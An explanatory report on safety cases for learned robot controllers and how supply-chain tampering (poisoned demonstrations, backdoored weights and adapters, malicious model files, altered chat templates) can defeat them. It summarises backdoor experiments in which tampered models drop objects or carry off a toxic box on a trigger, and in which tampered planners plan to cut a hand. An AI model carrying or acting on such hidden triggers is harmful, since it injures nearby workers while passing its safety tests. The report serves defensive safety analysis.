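# Safety cases for learned robot controllers and supply chain tampering

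## Learned robot controllers, safety cases and the points where tampering can enter

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for systems such as railways and nuclear plants, usually because a regulator or customer wants to see the reasoning before the system goes into service. These systems have mostly run on software that people wrote line by line. A growing number of robots instead use a learned controller, which is a neural network trained on data to turn the robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. Engineers can't check the controller's behaviour by reading its code, because nobody programmed that behaviour explicitly.

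This is a problem even when everyone involved is honest, and it gets worse if someone has deliberately altered the network. Supply chain tampering is when someone deliberately alters data, weights (the numbers that determine what a network does) or model files at any point between their origin and the running robot.

### What a learned controller does

The type now becoming standard for general-purpose robots is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and written or spoken instructions and outputs robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that modern models of this type share. A visual encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers. A language model combines those numbers with the instruction and, in some systems, with the positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into commands for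 the arm and gripper. In symbols, the whole model is a probability distribution

π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)

over the next action a_t, given everything the sensors have registered up to time t (written o_≤t) and the instruction l. The θ stands for the weights. OpenVLA, the open model on which most of the published attack and defence studies run, has seven billion of them.

The vision and language parts of the model first learn from images and text on the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, in this case demonstrations. These are recordings of a robot doing a task, often with a person steering it. The usual method, behaviour cloning, adjusts θ to minimise −Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) over all the recorded steps, which makes the demonstrator's action at each step more probable. The formula gives bad demonstrations the same weight as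 good ones. The recordings come from many places, and one widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

Retraining billions of weights for each new site costs too much for most users, so they train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes what the base model does. In the standard technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the base model's weight matrix W stays fixed and the adapter adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the robot runs on W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the nearly 17 million in W. An adapter this small is quick to send and swap, but it can still change every movement the arm makes.

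### A packing arm and its safety case

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes in a warehouse beside workers. The integrator, the firm that assembled the installation from other firms' parts, downloaded an open-weight base model from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish models. It bought demonstrations of box packing from a vendor and trained an adapter on them. A separate safety controller with no neural network limits the arm's speed and force.

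A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm or a heavy box hanging over somebody's feet. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems doing the right thing when something fails. A safety function, such as a protective stop or the packing arm's speed limit, is meant to keep a specific risk acceptably low. The learned controller only packs and performs no safety functions.

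A fragment of the safety case for this arm might read:

- Claim: the arm does not hit a worker hard enough to injure.
- Argument: the safety controller keeps speed and force below the level that injures, whatever the learned controller commands.
- Evidence: force measurements from test collisions at the speed limit, and test records of the limiter cutting in.

A full case has many such fragments, with broad claims supported by narrower ones, and engineers usually draw it as a diagram. Two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation calls the three elements goals, strategies and solutions, and adds symbols for context and assumptions. The Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation calls them by the words in its name.

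The fragment above would still hold if the learned controller were hostile, as long as nobody had also tampered with the safety controller, but it deals only with impact. A limit on speed and force does not control what the gripper holds or where the arm releases a heavy box. For those hazards, the case may need claims about the learned controller itself: that the model the integrator tested is safe, that the model on the robot is the tested one, and that this remains true through updates. Tampering can defeat any of these claims, depending on where it enters.

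### From training data to the running robot

*Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) defines the supply chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware that go into developing a model. This definition ends when the model is ready for deployment, which is too early for a robot because the model file still has to reach the machine and will change again afterwards.

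The supply chain starts with training data. The packing arm depends on the data used to train its base model, which the integrator never sees, and on the demonstrations the integrator bought. Li and colleagues warn that poisoning a small fraction of recordings can plant a hidden behaviour without reducing performance on ordinary tasks.

The next point where tampering can enter is the base model. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) review 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large pretrained models. They observe that attacks on a model's weights typically need full access to the model and control over its training. These are hard for an outsider to get, but the publisher of a base model already has both, and so does anyone who downloads the model, retrains it and uploads the result under a similar name.

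Hugging Face is the largest hub. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that it hosts over 2.1 million models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports a November 2026 scan of 3.27 million public repositories. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload and has other scanners for risky file types, but these scanners look for malicious software and do not test how a robot would move.

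The adapter's behaviour comes from the demonstrations, even though the adapter feels safe because the integrator made it. Li and colleagues describe how a customer can put malicious behaviour into an adapted model by sending a poisoned dataset to a fine-tuning service, without access to the full set of weights. The vendor who sold the packing demonstrations is in much the same position.

Engineers then have to make the model fit the robot's computer, often by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, for instance as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) counts this conversion as a separate attack surface. It cites studies on language models and object detectors in which the side effects of compression trigger bad behaviour. Even without tampering, conversion changes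 nearly every number in the file, so a direct comparison with the original file cannot show that the two contain the same model.

Installation copies the model to the robot and relies on other software to load and run it, and that software has vulnerabilities. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported a critical flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform. The program that runs the learned controller and the program on the robot exchange messages over a network, and both unpacked incoming messages in a way that let an attacker run any code without a password. The vulnerability database GCVE lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected and records the exploitation status on 24 April as "proof of concept", meaning a working demonstration existed.

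The last stage is repeated updates, such as an adapter for a new box size, a newer base model or a patch to the loading software. Each update sends new files through some part of the same chain. Herpig adds that a system that keeps learning in service extends the chain for as long as it runs.

### Harmful code and altered behaviour

Two different things go by the name of a malicious model, and defences against one do little against the other.

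In the first, the model file carries harmful code. Some file formats can store more than numbers. The best known is pickle, a Python format that can run instructions when a program opens the file. Safer formats hold only weights, but many models still don't use them. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 21% of the models came only as pickle files. Avoiding pickle does not remove the risk. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading tools advertised as secure, and each flaw let a model file run arbitrary code.

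In the second kind, the file contains no malicious code, but the weights make the network misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger, which is a particular input or situation. Otherwise the network behaves normally. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a detector that loads each model in an isolated process, records every request the model makes to the operating system, and raises an alarm at patterns such as reading a password file and then opening a network connection. This works well on harmful code, however it is disguised, but it would miss a packing controller with a backdoor in its weights. That controller opens the same files and does the same arithmetic as an untampered one, and differs only in the numbers it outputs.

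Düzgün describes attacks on language models that left the weights unchanged. The attackers instead altered the chat template, a short program inside the model file that arranges the user's words before the model processes them, to insert extra instructions. A vision-language-action model also takes its instructions as text, so any file that shapes that text can affect how the robot moves. An equivalence claim, the claim that the model on the robot matches the evaluated model in every respect that matters for safety, therefore has to cover more than the weights.

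### When the tampering happens

Suppose the bought demonstrations contain a hidden trigger. The integrator trains the adapter on them, tests the arm for a month and reports good results. Because the tampering happened before evaluation, the results accurately describe the tampered model, and the robot runs the same model the integrator tested. But the good results don't show that the model is safe, because none of the tests included the trigger.

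If tampering happens between evaluation and installation, the tests cover a good model but the robot receives a different one. Someone might replace the adapter on a file server, for example, or interfere with the quantization step. More testing of the original model would not detect the change, so the safety case needs evidence of how the file was handled after evaluation, such as signatures and provenance records.

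A robot keeps receiving files after its safety case is approved and signed, so an attacker can wait until then to make a change. Düzgün documents an attack on language models that relied on this delay. Two models from a campaign called Mir2k carried a Windows remote-access program in a part of the file that loading software never reads. On 26 November 2026, days after the upload, whoever ran the campaign rewrote the chat templates so that each model's replies would tell users to run a command that unpacked the hidden program. Anyone who tested the models before that change would have had normal conversations with them. An integrator whose robots automatically fetch the latest version of a base model is exposed to the same tactic.

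### Malicious models on public hubs

Harmful code in model files is well documented. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a scanner that ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside the Chinese company Ant Group. Among 705,991 models, it found 91 malicious ones, published between March 2022 and June 2024. It also found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some of these were researchers' proofs of concept and did no direct harm.

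Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about four in ten thousand there. They class only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an outsider a command line on the victim's computer and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they detected it. The other posed as a LoRA adapter and, when loaded, collected details of the host computer and sent them to outside servers. An integrator looking for a ready-made packing adapter could have downloaded something very similar. Scanning on Hugging Face continued to 19 August, covering 224,164 models, and found another 105 malicious ones, including two that were real-world malware.

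These counts are best read as minimums. Ali and Case ran four other scanners on a sample of 10,000 models, and those scanners raised 565 alarms in total. Eight of the alarms were genuine, and Ali and Case's own detector had caught only five of those eight.

Düzgün found fewer malicious models, five from two actors, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November 2026. This does not contradict the other counts, because Düzgün examined GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer, and looked for tricks with templates and hidden bytes that are unrelated to pickle.

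The hub is also a target. In July 2026 Hugging Face confirmed that an attack powered by an AI agent had hit it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). This does not by itself establish that anyone changed a hosted model, but it weakens the assumption that a file under a trusted publisher's name is the one the publisher uploaded.

None of the three scans tested for backdoors in weights, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common such backdoors are. For robots, the evidence so far comes from laboratories. Gong and colleagues list eight studies from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers compromised a robot's model through its training or through the examples that condition it. There seems to be no public record of a tampered learned controller in a deployed robot. This is weak reassurance, because a backdoor that was triggered once in a warehouse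 would look much like an ordinary malfunction, and an investigator would need a reason to suspect the weights.

Takeovers of the surrounding software are easier to document. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) recounts how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range, without a password. The attack exploited a flaw in the robot's software and involved no tampered model, but an attacker with the same control could also replace any model files stored on the robot.

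## How deliberate tampering differs from the faults functional safety was built for

If the packing arm drops a heavy box on someone, investigators will look first for a worn gripper pad, a broken sensor wire or a mistake in the training data. Functional safety has methods for all of these. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) lists the assumptions behind functional safety's reliability calculations: the system doesn't change much over time, components fail independently and at random, and the people around the system are honest. Supply chain tampering can violate all of these assumptions.

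### Random failures, systematic faults and malicious alterations

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general international standard for functional safety. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* reproduces its two categories of failure. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because the hardware has degraded. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. A worn brake in the arm's elbow fails at random, while a speed limit entered in the wrong units fails systematically, in every arm with that setting. According to *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, the drilling industry's glossary, a systematic failure happens with probability 1 once the conditions for it are met.

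Some failures are hard to classify as random or systematic even without an attacker. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons flipping a bit in memory. Such a flip happens at a random time even though no part has worn out.

IEC 61508 treats all software failures as systematic, and a network's weights count as software, so a failure caused by a backdoor in them would be systematic too. The standard's definition of systematic failure doesn't mention intent. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies faults by eight criteria, including whether a person caused the fault and with what objective. People cause non-malicious faults through mistakes they don't notice or through bad decisions, such as taking a shortcut to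 save money. They introduce malicious faults to do harm or to alter how the system works.

A malicious change made during development is in the same category as Trojan horses and logic bombs, which are code that does nothing until a chosen event occurs. A backdoor in a learned controller closely resembles a logic bomb. In Avizienis and colleagues' terms, it is a dormant fault until the trigger appears.

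### Three hard cases

Suppose the gripper opens too early in 200 of the demonstrations the integrator bought, and all 200 show boxes with the same printed mark. A tired operator may have recorded all of one supplier's boxes in a single afternoon, or somebody may have planted the recordings. The files and the controller trained on them could be identical either way. The classification separates a mislabelled dataset from a poisoned one by the objective of the person responsible, which the data doesn't record.

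A falling box can injure a worker whether the errors behind it were accidental or deliberate, but the difference affects what counts as evidence. Accidental errors tend to collect where recording was difficult, so tests on boxes from the same warehouse have a fair chance of finding some of them. But an attacker would put errors where nobody is likely to test.

If a failing disk flips some bits in a model file, the file's checksum (a short number computed from its contents) will almost certainly no longer match the reference value. Someone who deliberately replaces the file can also replace the reference value with a new checksum, so the check reliably detects tampering only if that value is out of the attacker's reach. Railways have had the same problem. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, notes that the railway standard for safe communication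 deals with threats from technical sources and the environment, and that its methods only partly protect against intentional attacks.

A careless contractor might leave the default password on the server that stores the adapters. A hostile one could do the same on purpose and use the password later. Avizienis and colleagues divide non-malicious human faults into accidents and incompetence, and they expect that identifying incompetence may take a board of inquiry or a court. Training might cure the carelessness, but it wouldn't stop a hostile contractor. A stranger could also find the careless contractor's open server and swap an adapter. Any resulting accident would have two causes, a non-malicious fault inside the system and a malicious one from outside that exploited it.

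### How integrity levels turn failure rates into targets

IEC 61508 gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which rises with the amount of risk the function has to remove. Each level corresponds to a range of permitted failure rates, which *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant or frequent use | Chance of dangerous failure each time, for a function in rare use |
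|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The packing arm's speed limiter works constantly, so the hourly column applies. If the arm runs day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, the limiter would fail dangerously about once in 114 years at the weaker end of SIL 2 and about once in 1,140 years at the stronger end.

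Engineers show that hardware meets the target by adding up the failure rates of its parts. Suppose the limiter's sensor fails dangerously 2 times in 10 million hours, its logic unit once and its power switch 3 times. If any one of these failures disables the limiter, the total is 6 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which is within SIL 2.

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that nobody can deduce software's reliability from random failure rates, because software doesn't wear out and all its faults are systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that trying to would not help uncover the design problems that cause software to fail. Safety standards therefore call for stricter development and checking of software as the safety level rises.

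A deterministic fault can still have a failure rate. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the argument that statistics has no place in software analysis. A program that fails on a certain input always fails on that input, but the input may arrive at random. Suppose an honestly trained packing controller always drops boxes that are wet on one side. If such a box arrives once every 10,000 hours on average, the controller drops boxes at that same average rate.

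If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, operation without failures is evidence that the rate is low. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per million hours, an integrator needs about 3 million hours without a failure, which is 100 robot arms running continuously for nearly three and a half years.

### Why an attacker has no failure rate

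The calculation assumes that inputs arrive independently of their effects. That is true of wet boxes, but an attacker chooses when to present a trigger. The trigger might never appear in 3 million hours of testing and then appear every minute for an afternoon, so a longer test would not limit how often it could appear in use.

Repairs don't bring the failure rate back down either. *The Notion of Security Risk* gives the example of an electrical protection device that malfunctions about once a year. An intruder reprograms the device to malfunction. The staff reset or replace it, and the next day the intruder does it again. The hazard now occurs daily, but the safety analysis accepted the risk only on the assumption that it occurred yearly.

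Cars have a similar weakness. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) analyses a headlamp system that depends on the network connecting a car's electronic units. Accidental failure of that network is very rare, but an intruder with access can easily flood it with traffic.

According to *"Security Risk" and Probability* (Thomas, 2017), the chance of a successful attack depends on whether there is a vulnerability, whether someone has the motive and ability to exploit it, whether the defences work at the time, and whether an attacker is already inside. Most of these factors don't depend on how well the arm was built, and an attacker's ability can change overnight if someone publishes stolen hacking tools.

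Menon and Vidalis point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that the usual formula for risk, likelihood times consequence, treats the two factors as independent, although an attacker may be more motivated when the consequences are larger. An attacker may therefore pick a severe hazard that the integrator accepted because it was very unlikely.

Attacks do have frequencies. Ali and Case, for example, found four malicious models in ten thousand on Hugging Face. That number is useful to a hub deciding how many people to hire for scanning, but it is little help in estimating the risk to one warehouse, which depends on whether anybody wants to harm its workers or its owner. Security standards still use probability, though. *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again* quotes the definition of risk in IEC 62443, the main series of standards on industrial cybersecurity, which includes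 the probability that a particular threat will exploit a particular vulnerability.

Nobody can say how often an attacker will make the packing controller command a dangerous speed, but engineers can measure how often the limiter holds when the controller does so. That conditional probability is much easier to defend. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) takes a similar approach, simulating infrastructure under attack by an explicitly described adversary. It notes that anyone using such a model has to justify that the simulated attacks adequately represent the possible ones.

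### Two channels with the same weights

Safety engineers often protect against failure by duplicating a function. If two independent channels can each stop a machine, and each fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of demands. That is better than IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim for a single safety function. Engineers know that real channels share power supplies, heat and maintenance crews, so they usually assume that some fraction of failures hits both at once. If the fraction is 5%, the pair fails together about 51 times in a million demands instead of once.

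Now suppose the two channels are computers that each run a neural network to spot a hand near the gripper. Both load the same weights, and someone has tampered with those weights so that the network misses hands whenever a trigger is in view. If the trigger is present in a fraction q of demands, and the channels otherwise fail independently, they fail together with probability

q + (1 − q) × 1/1,000,000.

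With a trigger in one demand in 10,000, this comes to about 101 in a million, about a hundred times the independent figure. When the attacker deliberately shows the trigger, q is 1 and the second channel adds no protection.

The one-in-a-million figure was doubtful for this design even without tampering. Two copies of a network make the same errors when given the same image, so duplication mainly protects against faults in the computers that run them.

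Using two different networks makes the attacker's job harder, but it helps less against tampering than against accidental faults. Menon and Vidalis note that a targeted threat can undermine diversity, and that a design with more varied components has more supply chains to attack. Two different base models can also share a backdoor if the integrator fine-tunes both on the same poisoned demonstrations.

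Redundancy has exposed at least one attack. StJohn-Green and Wetherill describe an intrusion into a Triconex safety system, which shuts down industrial plant in an emergency. The intruder apparently made a mistake, and the system's triple-redundant integrity checks detected it. Comparing redundant channels can expose tampering that makes them differ, but not tampering that makes them all wrong in the same way.

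### From one robot to a fleet

Suppose the integrator installs 500 packing arms, and the speed limiter on each fails dangerously once in a million hours. A limiter somewhere in the fleet then fails about every 2,000 hours, or 83 days. If the failures are independent, two limiters should fail in the same hour about once in 900 years. A company can plan for failures at this rate with spare parts and one technician on call.

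If all 500 arms run the same tampered adapter, a single trigger can affect all of them, such as a date or packaging that reaches every site in the same week. Each arm's hazard analysis may have considered one dropped box and one injured worker, but nobody rated the risk of 500 arms dropping boxes on the same morning.

An accidental mistake in a shared adapter would also be present in every arm, but the wet boxes that expose it turn up at different sites on different days, so the integrator can stop the rest of the fleet after the first few accidents. An attacker can choose a trigger that leaves no time for this. If no arm has encountered the trigger, millions of hours without an accident across the fleet are also no better evidence than the integrator's month of tests.

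### Tampering as a systematic fault

Engineers disagree about whether tampering belongs within functional safety. One answer is to treat it as another systematic fault and deal with it through the development process. The wording of IEC 61508 allows this, because a backdoor has a definite cause and only a change to the model or the way it was made will remove it. Braband describes both the causes of attacks and the vulnerabilities they exploit as systematic, and assumes that the safety process can treat threats as particular hazards. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) proposed a change to the standard that would require engineers to consider vulnerabilities during hazard analysis and fulfil the resulting security requirements.

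The half of a safety analysis that deals with consequences can be reused unchanged for deliberate tampering. Ladkin argued on a safety engineers' mailing list that a system's properties determine the consequences of an event in the same way whether it was accidental or intended. Bishop (2015), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, agreed about the consequences but not about the causes. Conventional safety analysis works from a fairly stable list of things that can go wrong, while new forms of attack on the same system keep appearing. A process built to catch mistakes also relies on its own staff, and the person who signs the review may be a hostile contractor.

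Supporters can reply that a process may include hostile people and may run more than once. StJohn-Green and Wetherill want security assessment to be continuous, and they want organisations to be able to recognise when their last assessment no longer holds. This is a good reply, but with it the approach loses one of its attractions, which was that a systematic fault stays fixed once engineers have removed it.

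### Tampering as a matter for security

Another answer leaves tampering to security specialists and lets safety engineers assume that those specialists have succeeded. Its best-known statement is IEC's technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), known as IEC TR 63069, which gives non-binding guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is a "security environment", which it defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Safety engineers then evaluate safety functions on that assumption.

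The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, divides the work in the same way. It limits its safety specification to functional safety and leaves malicious attacks to a separate analysis of the finished installation.

Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objects that the report never calls for a check that the security analysis is complete, so safety engineers may be relying on incomplete protection. Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, complains that the definition doesn't help anybody build such an environment or prove they have one. Separation can also hide conflicts. Ladkin gives the example of an airport terminal that should stay open all night so that people can use the vending machines, but should open only when guards are on duty. If separate teams write the two requirements, somebody still has to compare them.

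The reply is that specialists have to divide the work somehow, because attack methods change much faster than physical hazards and few companies could reopen a whole safety case for every security patch. Assumptions are also a normal part of a safety case, provided each one is stated and someone is responsible for it. Ladkin prefers a definition from the European standards body ETSI, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats and attackers. A safety engineer can at least see what such a list omits.

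Even this version fits supply chain tampering badly. Firewalls and passwords keep intruders out, but the integrator itself brings in a poisoned adapter. The security environment would have to cover the demonstration vendor and the publisher of the base model, and the integrator controls neither. The approach is still being developed. In April 2025 the German standards body DIN began a project, *Framework for safety and security*, for a technical specification with the same number that will contain requirements as well as recommendations.

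### Tampering as a risk scored by effort

A third group keeps the idea of levels but bases them on the attacker. IEC 62443 has four security levels, ranging from level 1 for casual or unintended violations to level 4 for skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. Braband stresses that these security levels do not simply correspond to safety integrity levels (SILs).

A German railway guideline from 2015, DKE 0831-104, shows how the scoring works. Analysts rate a realistic attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4. Low resources and common knowledge give a preliminary level of 2, and knowledge specific to the system raises it to 3. Extensive resources give 4 regardless of know-how, because the attacker can buy skill. The analysts then subtract one level, and never more, if the attacker must be on site, could be traced or could do only limited damage.

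For the packing arm, an anonymous uploader with little money but a good knowledge of robot models would score 3. An employee of the demonstration vendor with the same skills would also start at 3 but might drop to 2, because the vendor keeps records and investigators could trace the recordings. The lower score looks wrong, because the employee has far better access to the arm's training data. The integrator would have to protect against the higher of the two scores, but a rule written for railway signals can still produce misleading scores when applied to a supply chain.

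Braband prefers this method to one in a draft of IEC 62443 that failed its vote. The draft rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the two ratings and divided the result by 4 to find how much protection was needed. Multiplying them isn't meaningful because the ratings only show order, and an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2.

Critics of the German method say it focuses on the attacker and neglects the different ways an attack could unfold. Braband accepts this and suggests using a list of attack scenarios to check the chosen level. A harder objection to answer is that the effort an attack requires can fall sharply. A skilled team may take a year to develop an attack, but *The Notion of Security Risk* observes that once it exists, people can sell it or give it away.

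In that work, analysts therefore count the barriers that remain and leave out the effort needed to overcome them. At level 1, nobody knows of the vulnerability. At level 2, someone knows of it but has no way to exploit it. At level 3, a method of attack exists, and at level 4, there is also a way to get the attack into the system. At level 5, the attack is already installed. Analysts combine the level with the severity of the hazard and note whether the attack needs a person to trigger it.

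A packing arm with a backdoored adapter is at level 5 from its first day of work. The integrator can't tell this from the score, because it can count only the barriers it knows about. The integrator can still work out what an arm at level 5 could do to a worker without estimating anybody's motives.

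## Why a tampered controller can pass its safety tests

The integrator tested the packing arm for a month and saw nothing wrong. Engineers can use results like these to estimate an upper limit on how often the arm will fail. This reasoning is sound for accidental faults, but it fails if the controller contains a hidden trigger.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, set out a version of this reasoning for use in safety cases. It starts from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. Testers draw inputs at random from the profile, and the share that goes wrong is an estimate of the chance of failure on the next random input. For the packing arm, the argument runs:

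- Premise: the test boxes resemble the boxes the arm will handle in use, in the same proportions.
- Premise: the arm packed every test box without dropping one.
- Conclusion: the arm will rarely drop a box in use.

The limit that testing can put on the failure rate depends on the number of tests, just as the limit on failures per hour depended on the hours of operation. If the arm drops each box with probability p, its chance of packing N boxes in a row without a drop is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. After N trials without a failure, the integrator can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 boxes without a drop, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. That is a loose limit, since an arm that packs 5,000 boxes a day could still drop one or two daily.

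Now suppose someone has tampered with the learned controller so that it drops the box whenever a certain object is in view, and that this object turns up by chance once in 10 million boxes. The probability that 10,000 tests include it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the time, the tampered arm gets the same perfect score as a good untampered one, so the score barely helps to tell them apart. If the integrator thought before the tests that there was a 1% chance of a backdoor, the results should lower that only to 0.999%.

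The arm really did pass, and the arithmetic is correct. Even the conclusion holds while the trigger turns up only by chance, because one extra drop in 10 million boxes hardly matters. The premise that fails is that the tests resemble real use, because an attacker can change what real use looks like after the tests are over. If the trigger is present for a fraction q of boxes and causes a drop with probability a, the overall rate is

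qa + (1 − q)p.

During the tests, q, the share of boxes that carry the trigger, was one in 10 million. If an attacker raises it to one in a hundred and the trigger works 97% of the time, the arm will drop about 97 boxes in every 10,000, more than thirty times the upper limit on the drop rate that the tests supported. The attacker may not need to enter the warehouse, because a packing arm handles goods that outsiders send in.

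The integrator can still use the test result in the safety case to claim that the arm drops fewer than 3 boxes in 10,000 as long as nobody deliberately presents a trigger. But this claim is also true of the tampered arm, so it is not evidence that the model has not been tampered with.

### Robot experiments

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Researchers tamper with a model, then measure how well it still does ordinary tasks and what it does when the trigger is present.

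In the simplest case, the robot fails. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) tampered with OpenVLA so that it completed almost no tasks once the trigger appeared. The arm's path began normally, then drifted away from the objects until the grasp failed. They got similar results with another open model, SpatialVLA, on three tasks in a second simulator, SimplerEnv. The success rates there are all multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten runs.

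A robot that competently does the wrong thing may be more dangerous than one that fails. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack designed to make two models, π0 and OpenVLA, pick up a box with a toxic warning label and put it down to the right of the work surface, whatever the instruction. With the labelled box in view, π0 did this in 97.0% of runs and OpenVLA in 58.4%. In most of its remaining runs, OpenVLA went for the box but failed to grasp or place it, and it completed at most 2.5% of the user's tasks in any suite.

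In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied dropped loads, a hazard that the packing arm's speed and force limiter can't prevent. Their tampered OpenVLA opened its gripper while carrying an object, nearly always within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. It also did this in 96% of usable runs on a suite of tasks not used in the tampering.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such behaviour in a running robot, illustrates all three attacks on the same task, which is to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA the robot moves away from the objects, under GoBA it carries off the toxic box, and under DropVLA it approaches an object but then opens its gripper.

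These studies define success differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests several attacks on three open models under one protocol. It also adds a new attack, which counts as successful only if the robot carries out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. Making the robot fail its task is not enough. Ranges in the table cover different suites, triggers or degrees of tampering.

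| Experiment | Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed after tampering (untampered model in brackets) | With the trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 93.3–100% (95.0–98.3%) | Completes 0–5% of tasks |
| *BadVLA* | SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 70% (70–80%) | Completes no tasks |
| GoBA | π0, LIBERO | 87.3–99.1% (85.2–98.8%) | Achieves attacker's goal in 97.0% of runs |
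| GoBA | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 58.9–92.9% (53.7–88.4%) | Achieves attacker's goal in 58.4% |
| *DropVLA* | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 98.5–99.2% of the untampered model's rate | Opens gripper in 98.7–99.8% |
| *DropVLA* | π0-fast, real Franka arm | Not reported | Opens gripper in 20% |
| *AttackVLA* | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 87.6% | Follows attacker's sequence in 75.4% |
| *AttackVLA* | SpatialVLA, LIBERO | 61.0% | Follows attacker's sequence in 51.6% |
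| *AttackVLA* | π0-fast, LIBERO | 75.5% | Follows attacker's sequence in 48.2% |
| *AttackVLA* | π0-fast, real Franka arm | 60% | Follows attacker's sequence in 50% |

Ordinary tests would have produced only the results in the third column. In the GoBA experiments, tampered OpenVLA scored higher than the untampered version in all four suites, and tampered π0 did so in three. In the BadVLA experiments, tampered OpenVLA lost at most five percentage points, and tampered SpatialVLA lost ten on one of its three tasks. An integrator could not have noticed either loss without the untampered models for comparison.

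### Tampered task planners

Some robots use a language model one level above the controller to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps that other software carries out. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tampered with seven such planners at Binghamton University. They changed only the small set of numbers added to the language model to fit it to a particular robot's work. These numbers play much the same role as the packing arm's adapter.

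When a request contained a trigger word, the planners produced the full harmful plan in at least 97.3% of cases. For a kitchen robot, the plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. Accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 99.4% or higher.

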